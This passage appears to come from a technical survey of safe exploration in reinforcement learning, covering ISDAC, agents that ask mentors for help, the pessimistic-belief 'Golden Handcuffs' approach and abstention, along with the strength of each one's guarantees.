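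Li and colleagues prove that this probability satisfies a Bellman equation over states and beliefs, so an agent can learn it by bootstrapping. Exact beliefs are usually too hard to compute, so their algorithm, ISDAC, uses a neural network to summarise recent experience. When the estimated probability of staying safe is too low, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead. The proofs don't cover these approximations. The new task also has to resemble the training tasks.

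In one experiment, they tested ISDAC on a simulated running robot with a speed limit of 1.5. The robot trained on 100 target speeds between 0 and 3, then faced 30 new ones. Across three training runs, ISDAC kept violations near zero and still earned competitive rewards. A standard method for learning across tasks broke the limit often, and adding a cap on expected cost reduced the violations but didn't bring them close to zero. Only the rewards differed between tasks, while the speed limit and the robot's mechanics stayed the same. The experiment shows that the agent can respect a familiar limit while pursuing a new goal, but it doesn't test whether the agent can recognise a new danger.

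### Asking for help

A human or another trusted policy can show the agent what to do so that it doesn't have to test dangerous actions. Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and its adviser. It takes an action on its own only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the adviser might take that action too. Otherwise, it lets the adviser act and learns from the result. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least some minimum probability of taking the best action. The agent can outperform an adviser who often chooses badly among safe actions. If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the number of requests for help grows only about tenfold.

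*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) compares an agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run with its mentor's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfect mentor. This can happen because situations may differ so much that advice about one is no use in another.

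The problem becomes solvable if advice about one situation is nearly as good in similar ones and the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent asks the mentor for advice at random times and whenever a situation differs too much from those it has asked about. As runs get longer, both the extra probability of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero. How quickly this happens depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Without constants and logarithms, the bound on questions in a million-step run is 10% of steps for n = 1 and 72% for n = 10. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to environments where actions have permanent effects.

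Some guarantees ensure only that an agent will be safe in the limit, which allows any number of accidents before then. A designer can instead ask for a low total probability of catastrophe by a given time. One argument for accepting the weaker guarantees is that a freak hardware fault could feed an agent any false evidence, so no agent can be certain to stay safe for its whole life, but this only rules out certainty. A falling average risk isn't enough to keep the total probability low. If the risk per step is 1/√T in a run of T steps, each step has a risk of only 0.1% when T is a million, but the agent is almost certain to have a catastrophe during the run.

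Plaut and colleagues limit the total risk relative to the mentor. Kosoy's bound also applies at finite horizons, but such bounds can be too weak to use. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an adviser who takes the best action 10% of the time, Kosoy's bound on the lost reward falls below 10% of the maximum only for horizons above 300 billion steps, even if an unspecified constant in the formula is as low as 1.

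In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent cautious by changing its beliefs instead of its utility function. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. If L is 1,000, a 0.1% chance of receiving −L forever cancels out an otherwise perfect future. Experience makes the agent confident that familiar behaviour won't lead to −L, but it can't be confident about anything new. A mentor takes over when the agent's estimated value falls to −1 or below, and at random times to explore.

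Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that the agent's own optimisation won't trigger any event that a short enough rule can describe until a mentor has triggered it. The true environment has to be among those the agent considers possible, and the mentors themselves have to be safe. The share of steps that the mentors control shrinks to zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's schedule gives them about 70% of steps after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion.

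An agent without a mentor may still be able to abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* assumes that similar situations give similar rewards and that acting is beneficial in the most familiar one. The agent acts only in situations close enough to that one, and stops where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. Its average loss per step, compared with the best policy, approaches zero, although the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An agent that always acts on the first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to explore and should always abstain.
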